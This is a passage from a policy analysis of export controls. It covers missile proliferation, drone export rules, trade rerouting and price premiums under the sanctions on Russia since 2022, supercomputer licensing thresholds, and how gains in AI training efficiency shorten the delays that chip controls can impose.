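North Korean missile sales had fallen to a low level by the early 2000s. Pollack thinks the most likely reason was pressure on the buyers, which he considers the most successful of the four policies he examines. Egypt, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, all aligned with the United States to some extent, appear to have quietly stopped buying. Libya seems to have stopped with its disarmament deal in 2003. The evidence is thin, since it includes only a handful of news reports of American pressure, and some buyers may have needed fewer missiles.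 Pressure failed with Iran and Syria, which moved from buying North Korean missiles to developing new ones with North Korea.

Pollack gives little credit to sanctions or the seizure of shipments. Organised seizures began only in May 2003, after the trade had shrunk. He considers missile defence, the fourth policy, counterproductive because it seems to have encouraged Iran, Syria and North Korea to build larger and more sophisticated arsenals.

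North Korea may have depended on Russia, a member of the regime. In October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile, and a later analysis concluded that North Korea had also relied on Russian missiles and technology for its Scuds and Nodongs. Karp comments that this casts doubt on either Russia's compliance or its law enforcement. Imported parts also still mattered to Iran. American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010.

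Specialists disagree about how much Iran needed such imports. Karp cites Uzi Rubin's view that export controls could no longer stop Iranian industry, and that foreign parts mainly sped up its work. On that view, controls could still delay a particular missile but could no longer prevent Iran from eventually building it.

Iran has since become an exporter, supplying ballistic missiles to Yemen and Russia. North Korea has also supplied them to Russia. Russia has used Iranian Shahed drones against Ukraine as well. The regime's guidelines cover what members sell, and Iran is not a member, though Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, both former US National Security Council staff, say in an article republished by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler that Russia circumvented the guidelines to get the drones. Even a member could have considered exporting a Shahed case by case, because its warhead weighs only about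 50 kilograms.

These exports show that controls did not keep Iran or North Korea dependent on imports indefinitely, but not how long the two countries would have taken to end that dependence without controls. The exports also shorten future delays for other states, because a government that the regime's members refuse may now have two experienced suppliers outside it. It is less clear that a country worried about Western sanctions would risk buying from them, since their best-documented recent customers are Russia and forces in Yemen.

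### Drones treated as fighter jets

On 15 September 2025, the US State Department announced that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The regime has never covered crewed aircraft, so this removes the presumption of denial for drones like the MQ-9 Reaper. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025), the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

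The United States first tried to change the rules by agreement, making a series of proposals to other members from 2017 onwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). When these failed to win consensus, the first Trump administration decided in July 2020 to treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Biden administration kept that policy, and in January 2025 it gave officials more discretion to approve exports of Category I systems, missiles as well as drones, to certain partners. It still ruled out helping those partners build or acquire factories to make them.

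There is some logic in comparing large drones with crewed aircraft. When the regime began, an American official said it left out crewed aircraft because missiles offered far greater speed and surprise, and because comparable controls on the huge aircraft market were not feasible. Similar reasoning could apply to large drones, since an MQ-9 is slower than a fighter jet and several countries now sell large drones.

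Foreign availability is also the government's main commercial argument. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said the policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". In the CSIS paper, Tom Karako argues that American export refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drone and missile industries and helped China win customers. Chinese drones also come without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes.

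Karako blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022. But Reuters has reported another reason for withholding large drones from Ukraine, the fear that Russia might capture advanced technology. Looser missile rules would not have removed that concern.

Vaddi and Craft defend the January 2025 policy on different grounds, arguing that allies with strong conventional missiles and drones will feel less need for nuclear weapons, so exporting missile technology to them can help prevent nuclear proliferation. That may be true of an ally such as South Korea, but the argument is weaker for sales to countries that have shown less interest in a bomb.

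One objection is that a buyer could turn a large drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the conversion risk, and it is unclear whether any country is buying drones for that purpose. The danger of setting a precedent is probably greater. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rules on drones could legitimise relaxing those on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Karako already wants the United States to adopt a presumption of approval for close allies that would cover long-range missiles and help with producing them.

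The commercial argument is weaker for missiles than for drones. When several countries sell comparable drones, an American refusal may delay a buyer by only a few months. Far fewer countries are willing to sell large ballistic missiles or the factories to make them, so a refusal can still cause a long delay. Other members could also cite the American reinterpretation of the rules to justify their own exports, and the regime has no way to penalise them. The United States has so far kept some limits on smaller drones. Mondaq's *Critical Updates to Certain U.S. Export Controls for UAVs* describes a Commerce Department rule of August 2026 that lets exporters send many drones with less than three hours' endurance to most destinations without a licence, but keeps missile-related controls on any that can fly 300 kilometres or more.

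## What have the controls on Russia since 2022 done to prices and supply?

Western governments cut Russia off from much of their technology soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia replaced part of the lost supply through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and other places that had not joined the controls, often at much higher prices. Its total imports of banned goods still fell, but it kept getting many of the chips and other parts it needed for weapons. Trade studies measure the lost imports fairly well, but they do not show how many missiles or drones Russia failed to build as a result.

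The effects of these controls are much easier to measure than those of CoCom's. Governments introduced nearly two-thirds of their bans in the first few months of the war, and customs records cover the years before and after. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Trade Sanctions* that the bans eventually covered 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports by value. Much of the rest stayed legal, so researchers can compare banned goods with goods that the same countries kept selling.

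### The coalition and its list

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan led the coalition. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, also lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan as members. China, Hong Kong, Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates did not join.

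The partners could hardly have acted through the regimes, since Russia belongs to three of the four main ones and has reportedly blocked list updates in Wassenaar. They also have no formal body of their own for coordinating controls, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Their lists of banned products therefore differ a good deal. Egorov and colleagues scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. The EU and British lists scored 0.89, but the EU and Taiwanese lists scored only 0.16.

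In July 2023, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan agreed on the Common High Priority List, a shorter list of goods that Russia especially wanted for its weapons. It began with 38 items, according to BIS, the US export control agency, and later grew to 50. The list shows exporters which goods smugglers are most likely to seek. Its top tier consists of integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot make itself. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts, and computer-controlled machine tools.

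### How much of the trade came back

Egorov and colleagues followed individual shipments in Russian customs records up to December 2023 and matched them to about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country. To separate the effect of the bans from the general disruption of the war, they compared imports of banned goods with imports of other goods from the same country and of the same product from countries that still allowed its sale. Relative to these comparison imports, direct imports of banned goods fell by 55 percent on average, and by 72 percent by the end of 2023.

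Imports of the same products from ten places friendlier to Russia, including China and Turkey, rose by 138 percent on average. They started from a much smaller base, so the increase replaced only about half of the lost imports. Russia's total imports of the affected products fell by 27 percent relative to products that no country had banned. A second method, based on the months just before and after each product's first ban, gives a fall of 18 percent.

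Russian customs officers record where a good was made as well as where it was shipped from. In their records, about two-thirds of the increase in trade through friendly countries consisted of goods made in the countries that had banned their sale to Russia, so most of the increase was rerouted trade.

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and their colleagues, tracks trade by brand because many Western-branded goods are made in Chinese factories and never pass through the West. It compares March–December 2021 with the same months of 2023. For every $100 of direct trade in Western-branded dual-use goods that Russia lost, about $20 came back through traders in neutral countries and another $23 as similar goods under Chinese or other neutral brands, leaving a gap of about $57. For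 industrial goods, the two routes together replaced about $60 of every $100 lost.

The EBRD comparison gives Chinese substitutes a bigger role than Egorov and colleagues found. One likely reason is that China's trade with Russia was growing anyway. The EBRD comparison includes all the growth in neutral brands, whereas Egorov and colleagues looked only for growth above that of goods nobody had banned.

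Governments caused only part of the fall in supply, since many Western companies left Russia by choice. Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports dropped most for brands whose owners had announced a full withdrawal. Traders in neutral countries also gained the largest share of those brands' sales.

European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped early in the war, which drew suspicion to Central Asia and the Caucasus. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the abnormal increase never reached those countries. Exporters declared the goods for a neighbour of Russia and sent them across Russian territory, where they disappeared. Together, this diversion and resale from the region offset less than 10 percent of the effect of the controls overall, but more than half for many individual products. Governments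 restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in early 2023, and Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that the missing trade in those goods then declined somewhat relative to other goods.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) presents the KSE Institute's figures for high-priority goods through 2025. Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half their prewar average within months, then partly recovered from late 2022 as Chinese sales grew. China's share has since settled at about 75 percent, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war. Total imports remain below their prewar level and were down by more than half for an extended period.

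Earlier work by the same institute was less encouraging. In April 2024, according to the journalist Ben Aris, its researchers and a colleague at the Brussels think tank Bruegel concluded that imports of battlefield goods had returned almost to prewar levels. The newer figures rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data and the leaked records became patchy after 2023. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses some trade, especially from China and Hong Kong. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than they estimate.

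Supply routes can also close quickly when banks fear penalties. In December 2023, the United States authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. India's sales to Russia of one group of high-priority electronics rose from between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. An American official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July. It is less clear whether Russia went without the goods or bought them elsewhere.

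China is harder to pressure. In July 2026, the EU imposed sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. China responded the next day by banning exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including a Czech vehicle maker and a French drone manufacturer, according to the Associated Press' *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities in retaliation* (2026). A coalition that tries to stop goods reaching Russia through China may therefore lose supplies of its own.

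### Ball bearings, before and after

Ball bearings are on the high-priority list because weapons factories use them. Most makers of vehicles and machinery use them too. The Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies compared China's bearing exports to Russia in 2021 and 2024. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports that the value of these exports rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent. The table sets each 2021 figure at 100.

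| Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 100 | 176 |
| Quantity | 100 | 87 |
| Average price (value ÷ quantity) | 100 | 202 |

China sent Russia fewer bearings than before and charged twice as much for them, so the value of its exports rose even though it was not replacing Western supply. The price of tapered roller bearings, which carry heavier loads, nearly quadrupled. Some of the rise in prices could reflect Russia buying larger or better bearings, which customs statistics do not distinguish well.

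China therefore replaced none of the lost Western bearings, measured by quantity. Other countries probably replaced many of them. The tier of the list that includes bearings also covers optical parts and other components. Russia used to buy many of these goods from France, Germany and the United Kingdom, but after 2022 it bought far more from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Risinger and colleagues think the total value of imports in this tier has probably fallen little. Malaysia's sales reached $20 million in August 2024 but were below $1 million a month for most of 2025, so Russia has had to keep finding new sellers.

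The results varied widely between electronic products. In 2021, Russia bought static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, about equally from China and the coalition. By 2023, China had replaced nearly all of the coalition's sales. For parts used in radar, transmission and display equipment, China's share rose from 39 to 81 percent between 2021 and 2025, but the value of its sales fell by more than half. Russia's total imports of these parts therefore fell to less than about 24 percent of their 2021 value (39 ÷ 2 ÷ 0.81), and China's share grew mostly because other sellers stopped supplying them. Incomplete data for late 2025 may slightly exaggerate the fall in imports.

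### How much more does Russia pay?

Estimates of the extra cost to Russia range from zero to 300 percent (four times what other buyers pay), mainly because researchers have compared different things.

The Bank of Finland institute found that Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024. It compared this with a rise of 9 percent, but press accounts differ on which goods that figure covers. The Moscow Times (2025) says it covers similar Chinese goods sent to other countries, while Ma says it covers controlled goods that Russia bought from other suppliers. The first version fits better with the institute's finding that Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 percent extra.

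| Source | What it compares | Extra price |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow Times, on the Bank of Finland study | Chinese controlled goods sold to Russia, 2024 against 2021 | 87 percent |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia against China's other customers, 2025 | About 300 percent |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's price from all suppliers against the world price | Under 50 percent for most of the war |
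| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands against neutral ones in Russia, to 2023 | About 25 percent |
| Egorov and colleagues | Banned against unbanned products in Russia, to 2023 | None found |

Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better goods or smaller quantities, so the 300 percent figure does not isolate the effect of the controls. The premium hardly changed until Chinese sales grew in 2023, when it quickly doubled and then kept rising. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they combine prices for very different goods, and they do not claim that the controls caused the premium.

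Egorov and colleagues measured price as value per kilogram, using goods from every source. Russian firms may have switched to cheaper, poorer versions of the same products, which would hide a rise in the price of individual items. In that case the controls still hurt firms by leaving them with lower-quality goods. The brand study partly avoids this problem because it follows the same brand over time. It found that the extra price of Western brands rose until mid-2023 and then levelled off.

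Extra middlemen and the risk of punishment probably explain much of the mark-up on Western brands. Before the war, a single Russian distributor often handled a brand, but many new importers entered after it began. This makes it less likely that the mark-up came from a few Russian firms exploiting a monopoly. Chinese sellers of machine tools do seem to have pricing power, because Russia has few other places to buy them.

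The rise has lasted longer for Chinese goods than for Russia's imports as a whole. The premium over world prices appears to have fallen in recent months, although Risinger and Hilgenstock say this needs further study.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Investigators have found almost 2,800 foreign components in Russian military equipment destroyed or captured in Ukraine, according to KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. Almost all came from companies based in coalition countries. Most of these companies make the parts elsewhere, and distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey sell them on, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*. The parts found in this equipment must have reached a weapons factory, but they may have arrived before the controls began.

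The two main sources of trade data conflict: exporters' figures suggest that Russia's chip supply has fallen, while Russia's customs records suggest that it has risen. In 2021, the Netherlands exported about $20 million of top-tier chips to Russia a month, with a jump to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest supplier, but its reported sales barely replace the Dutch exports, let alone those of other countries. Russia's customs records, however, show that imports of semiconductors and related products had risen to about twice their 2021 value by the end of 2023.

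The Russian figure covers a broader group of products, and higher prices may explain part of the increase. But Russian customs also recorded goods that exporters had a reason to hide from their own governments, so its records are probably more accurate about what arrived. Russia therefore seems unlikely to have been short of chips overall in 2023, though it may have lacked particular models.

Egorov and colleagues also examined a list of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had linked to weapons production. They found no significant fall in imports of these goods relative to others, and possibly a rise. Wartime demand must have grown sharply, and their method could not fully remove its effect, so Russia might have imported far more without the controls. But the result shows that a determined government could still get such parts nearly two years after the bans began.

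### Did dearer parts mean fewer missiles and drones?

Russia could still mount large attacks more than four years into the war. In October 2026, EU leaders condemned an escalation of Russia's "large-scale, deliberate and systematic" missile and drone strikes, according to The Brussels Times. The controls therefore did not stop Russia from producing weapons, but it might have produced more if there had been no controls.

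Company accounts provide the closest available evidence on output. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost about 13 percent of their revenue relative to similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 18 percent. Firms with military contracts did no better than the rest. The value of government contracts won by affected firms fell by 31 percent, so the state did not make up for their losses with extra orders. But a company can lose civilian business while its missile workshop runs at full capacity, and secrecy laws exempt some firms from publishing accounts.

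When parts become more expensive, the price of the whole weapon rises by a smaller percentage. Suppose a hypothetical drone costs $50,000, including $10,000 of controlled parts. If the parts double in price, the drone costs $60,000, and a fixed budget buys one-sixth fewer drones. Russia was at war and valued these weapons highly, so it probably paid increases like this and spent less on something else. A missing part, however, can stop a production line whatever the budget.

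Customs data cannot show which of these happened, because they do not record the stocks Russia had at the start of the war, the factory that received a shipment, or whether a substitute part failed more often. They also cannot separate the effects of the controls from those of other limits on production. Ma reports that labour shortages and tighter government spending were also straining Russia's wartime economy in late 2025.

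Machine tools may matter more in the long run than parts. The 1987 National Academies panel thought controls did the most good when they covered machines that make other goods. Yet machine tools are the only tier of the high-priority list whose imports Russia has increased since 2022. Before the war, it bought most of them from coalition countries, which include the world's best producers. It now buys Chinese ones, and in 2025 it paid a premium of nearly 300 percent for them. The higher prices probably account for some of the increase in imports, and the Chinese machines may be less precise.

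Western machines already in Russia can also keep working for years. KSE Institute (2026) reports that the Smolensk aviation plant uses Swedish compressors to make Kh-59 missiles and drones, and that other Swedish equipment measures parts for cruise missile engines. New controls cannot remove those machines, but they can make spare parts and repairs harder to get.

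## How does the spread of a technology weaken controls on it?

Russia had to find new suppliers within months of the 2022 controls. Over longer periods, controls also weaken because the technology spreads. More countries learn to make a controlled item, ordinary goods begin to match the performance of controlled ones, and engineers learn to get the same result with less of a controlled input. Chemical weapons, supercomputers and AI training are each an example of one of these processes. All three processes shorten the delay a control can cause, but at very different speeds.

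### More sellers of chemical precursors

Many of the chemicals used to make chemical weapons, called precursors, also have ordinary industrial uses. During the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, UN investigators looking into chemical attacks found evidence that both countries had illicitly obtained precursors and materials from several Western states, according to *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a teaching unit. Australia then proposed that suppliers coordinate their controls, and 15 members founded the Australia Group in 1985.

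Iraq kept buying abroad, partly through brokers and from companies outside the group, and built plants near Fallujah to make some precursors itself. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had produced thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but its nerve agents were often impure and did not keep well. Controls may have contributed to the poor quality by forcing Iraq to use worse ingredients, but hurried wartime production could also explain it. It is even harder to tell how much the controls added to Iraq's costs, because a government at war might have wanted its own plants whether or not foreign companies would sell to it.

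OTA similarly judged in 1994 that export controls could make it harder and more expensive to produce large quantities of high-quality nerve agent safely, but were unlikely to stop a determined state from acquiring chemical weapons. As more countries industrialised, more would have civilian chemical industries that could also serve a weapons programme. Stricter safety and environmental standards added to the problem by leading ordinary chemical plants to adopt production technology once used only for the most toxic compounds.

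OTA expected controls to work best against nuclear weapons because bomb material is difficult and costly to produce, though simple centrifuges may be an exception. It expected little from controls on biological weapons because food and drug companies already used the basic equipment widely.

New suppliers can weaken a control even if most of them are reluctant to sell. Suppose each supplier outside the control has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of agreeing to a suspicious order. A buyer who approaches five of them has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one willing seller (1 − 0.9⁵). With twenty suppliers, the chance is 88 percent. This assumes each supplier decides independently. In practice, a warning from one government can deter several suppliers at once, and OTA noted that most countries and companies do not want to contribute to such weapons.

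The Australia Group has tried to keep up by admitting new suppliers, and now has 42 member states plus the European Union. But China, which OTA named as the significant exception in 1994, still has not joined, and the membership of all four main regimes has grown little since the 2010s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, partly makes up for this. It restricts sales of precursors to non-members, and OTA expected the treaty's inspections to serve as a kind of end-use check on chemicals and equipment already sold.

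### Ordinary computers overtake the threshold

Officials could control computers by speed, but ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1988, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that many computers had become commodity products, sold by manufacturers in so many countries that they were "effectively uncontrollable" (Markoff, 1988, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, The New York Times). Designers could link widely available microprocessors to get far more power. Like the 1987 National Academies panel, the committee wanted controls to focus on a narrow range of technology, including supercomputers and advanced chipmaking systems.

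Suppliers had lost control of many finished computers, but the Soviet Union was still well behind in making its own computers and the chips inside them. American companies had been producing 32-bit microprocessors since 1984. Soviet designers who visited the United States in the summer of 1988 said they were only just designing prototypes and needed another two years to start mass production, which implies a lag of about six years.

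The US government lifted export controls on the first personal computers in 1985. Over the next two decades it repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed a licence, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The table gives the main thresholds in MTOPS, the old measure of theoretical computing speed.

| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
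|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The general definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The general definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
| Early 2000 | 12,300 | The same civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | Buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers in those countries |
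| 2002 | 190,000 | Buyers in those countries |

The early and late figures are not strictly comparable, but the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Even so, it barely stayed ahead of the speeds of computers on the market. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China or Russia under the 1996 rules. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of a new Intel chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

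Commercial interests also encouraged these changes. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised a separate, lower licensing threshold from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS. The Commerce Department estimated that this would free about $30 billion of computer exports a year from licensing, roughly half of the computer exports that needed a license. According to OTA, the department had a good argument based on foreign availability, since in 1992 it had found computers faster than 12.5 MTOPS on sale from seven suppliers outside CoCom, including Brazil, China and India.

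Some members of Congress thought the government was relaxing the controls too quickly. A House committee led by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers had evaded them and were linking slower computers to make faster ones. Congress had already required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep such requirements. McLoughlin and Fergusson note complaints that presidents had raised the thresholds without properly explaining the consequences for national security.

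### A test of what suppliers can still control

In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a way to choose a threshold. Goodman had also led the 1988 committee. The three researchers argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military problem requires a fast computer, a country of concern has the scientific and military ability to work on that problem, and suppliers can keep track of the computers they sell. The study identified six traits that affect how well suppliers can keep track of them.

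| Trait | What makes a computer hard to control |
|---|---|
| Size | It runs in an ordinary room, without special cooling or power supplies |
| Age | Owners replace it within a few years and sell it second-hand |
| Scalability | The owner can add processors without the manufacturer's help |
| Number in use | There are too many to track (manufacturers put the limit anywhere from about 200 to several thousand) |
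| Sales channel | Dealers sell it, so no company follows it from factory to user |
| Entry price | The cheapest version costs less than about $500,000, which many university departments can afford |

A multiprocessor computer from Silicon Graphics had several of these traits. In March 1994, a version with two processors cost $128,000, and the full eighteen-processor version cost $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small version, which needed no special licence, and later add processor boards without telling anyone. Dealers could also undermine the controls. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American officials discovered in 1997 that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute in Changsha, China.

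Goodman and colleagues judged that such computers became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, once many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. In mid-1995, the fastest uncontrollable computers ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A threshold below that level would burden exporters without keeping the machines from determined buyers. Goodman and colleagues also found two groups of military uses that needed faster computers. One group, mostly in weapons research and development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. The other, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, started at about 10,000.

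In 1995, therefore, suppliers could still set a useful threshold between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. But the researchers expected uncontrollable computers to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. If they were right, suppliers would lose control over the first group of military uses within about two years and the second within about five. New uses that needed faster computers might appear, but controls would no longer keep the older ones out of reach.

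The researchers acknowledged that their test was partly subjective, because people disagree about how much effort is worth spending to track a computer. They had about three months and could interview the teams behind only a small fraction of the roughly 700 military applications they reviewed. MTOPS was also a crude measure of usefulness, because a group of linked workstations could match a supercomputer on problems that split into independent parts but did badly on others, such as weather prediction. Even so, a Georgia Tech publication listing for *Building on the Basics* says the study provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

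The same test helps explain why earlier computer controls worked better. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western high-performance computer during the Cold War. Manufacturers sold these machines directly, in small numbers, and the manufacturers' staff had to install and maintain them.

Losing control of fast computers probably mattered less for the spread of nuclear weapons than it sounds. OTA concluded that such computers had never been essential for designing even fairly sophisticated bombs. The United States had developed highly advanced ones with far slower machines. Faster computers mainly helped experienced designers refine their weapons with fewer experiments. According to a 1986 Energy Department report quoted by OTA, American designers needed 180 high-explosive tests for a weapon of the mid-1950s and fewer than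 five for a modern one. A country without data from its own nuclear tests would gain less from the same computer.

### India's home-built supercomputer

In 1992, India introduced the Param 8600, the first supercomputer developed in a third-world country. According to Goodman and colleagues, India decided to build its own because it was frustrated by the high price of foreign machines and by restrictions on their use. It had received a Cray for its weather service in 1986, but under conditions that kept its scientists from using it. Popular accounts usually give a narrower motive, an American refusal to sell India a Cray.

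India could not make the necessary chips, so its engineers linked 64 processors that anyone could buy, including Intel's i860, and reached a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second. That was roughly eight times the American supercomputer threshold of the time. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its official tests in the same year, ran at about twice the threshold. The United States was therefore trying to control computers slower than those India and China could already build. India also became a supplier, and by the mid-1990s its Param computers were running in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

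Peak speeds exaggerate the achievement, because software for many linked processors is hard to write and often leaves much of their power unused. India's main software centre had more than a hundred developers working on this problem. Engineers in India, China and Russia also lacked the close relationships with chipmakers that gave American companies early technical information. Goodman and colleagues expected them to stay at least several months behind American practice, and probably years behind for the most advanced systems. Controls on finished computers may have contributed to that lag, but India got around them by relying on Western chips that were already on general sale. Controls that also covered the chips would have been harder to evade, but much harder to enforce because manufacturers sold so many chips.

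India's Param supercomputer project is another example of controls encouraging domestic production. It is unclear how much time India lost because of the controls. A licensed Cray would have arrived sooner and with mature software, but if India could have used it only under strict conditions, Param may have been more useful to Indian scientists from the start.

### The same AI model from less computing power

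Goodman and colleagues also noticed that the computing power needed for a particular military problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods. This has happened very quickly in AI. Developers train a model by running huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer calculations. Even a control that stopped all new chips from reaching a country would therefore lose some of its effect, because the country could do more each year with the chips it already had.

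Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two causes of falling training costs. Better hardware provides more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each calculation. In their notation, a developer who invests *i* dollars gets a model with performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts money into calculations and *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time, with two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers move ahead as well.

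The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a threefold fall each year. Mosaic was selling cheap training, so its claim deserves some caution.

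These figures include the benefit of cheaper chips, which a country under export controls may not get. Better algorithms alone halved the number of calculations needed for the image task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or about a 2.5-fold gain each year. This rate is probably more realistic for a country that cannot import newer hardware, but it covers only image classifiers up to 2022, so today's rate for large language models could be quite different.

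### How long a tenth of the computing power lasts as a barrier

Suppose controls leave a target state with a tenth of the computing power that a leading country used to train a certain model. If efficiency triples every year, the state's chips can do three-tenths of the necessary work after one year and nine-tenths after two. They can do all of it after about 2.1 years. In general,

Delay = log(computing shortfall) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

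so a tenfold shortfall gives log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, the delay is log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.3 years. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Computing power left to the target state | 2.5-fold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| A tenth | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
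| A hundredth | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

Under these assumptions, controls on chips can cause a real delay only if suppliers cut off most of the supply. Halving the state's computing power delays it by less than a year. Cutting computing power from a tenth to a hundredth of its uncontrolled level is far harder for customs officers, but adds only as much delay as the first tenfold cut.

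The calculation assumes that the state learns about better algorithms as soon as the leaders do. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers have become much more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If each advance takes a year to leak or be rediscovered, the 2.1-year delay becomes 3.1 years, so secrecy may add about as much delay as a threefold cut in chips. But a state with excellent researchers might find better methods than its rivals, partly because a shortage of chips gives it more reason to look for them.

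The state's supply of chips may also change. If the state doubles its computing power every year through smuggling or domestic production while efficiency triples, the combined gain is sixfold a year and the delay falls to 1.3 years. A state that loses chips to wear or cannot repair them would fall further behind.

Besides computing power, training a large model takes skilled engineers and suitable data, and some efficiency improvements may work well only on very large systems. Where these factors hold a state back, it will wait longer than the formula implies, but chip controls will not have caused all of the delay. The state also needs chips to run the model after training it. With a tenth of a rival's computing power, it might match the rival's model two years later but still be able to run far fewer copies.

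### Catching up with a model or with its maker

By the time the target state matches the leader's old model, the leader will normally have a better one. If both sides' computing power stays the same, the state remains 2.1 years behind indefinitely. The gap can also grow if the leader spends more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-3 three years earlier. If higher spending raised the leader's advantage in computing power from tenfold to a hundredfold, the delay would rise from 2.1 to 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, even if the state's own position had not worsened.

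The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. After that, the leaders had almost nothing left to gain, and everyone else could catch up. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small lead can remain valuable. Some military uses of AI probably have a fixed goal, like reading digits, while others are probably races, like trading.

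When a model's capabilities are dangerous in themselves, the access effect matters more than the leader's advantage. Pilz and colleagues, like Sytsma, treat the delay as limited time to prepare defences, for example by using advanced models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. On the figures above, a tenfold restriction on chips would give governments one to three years. That may be enough to repair important software, but defences against a biological weapon could take much longer.

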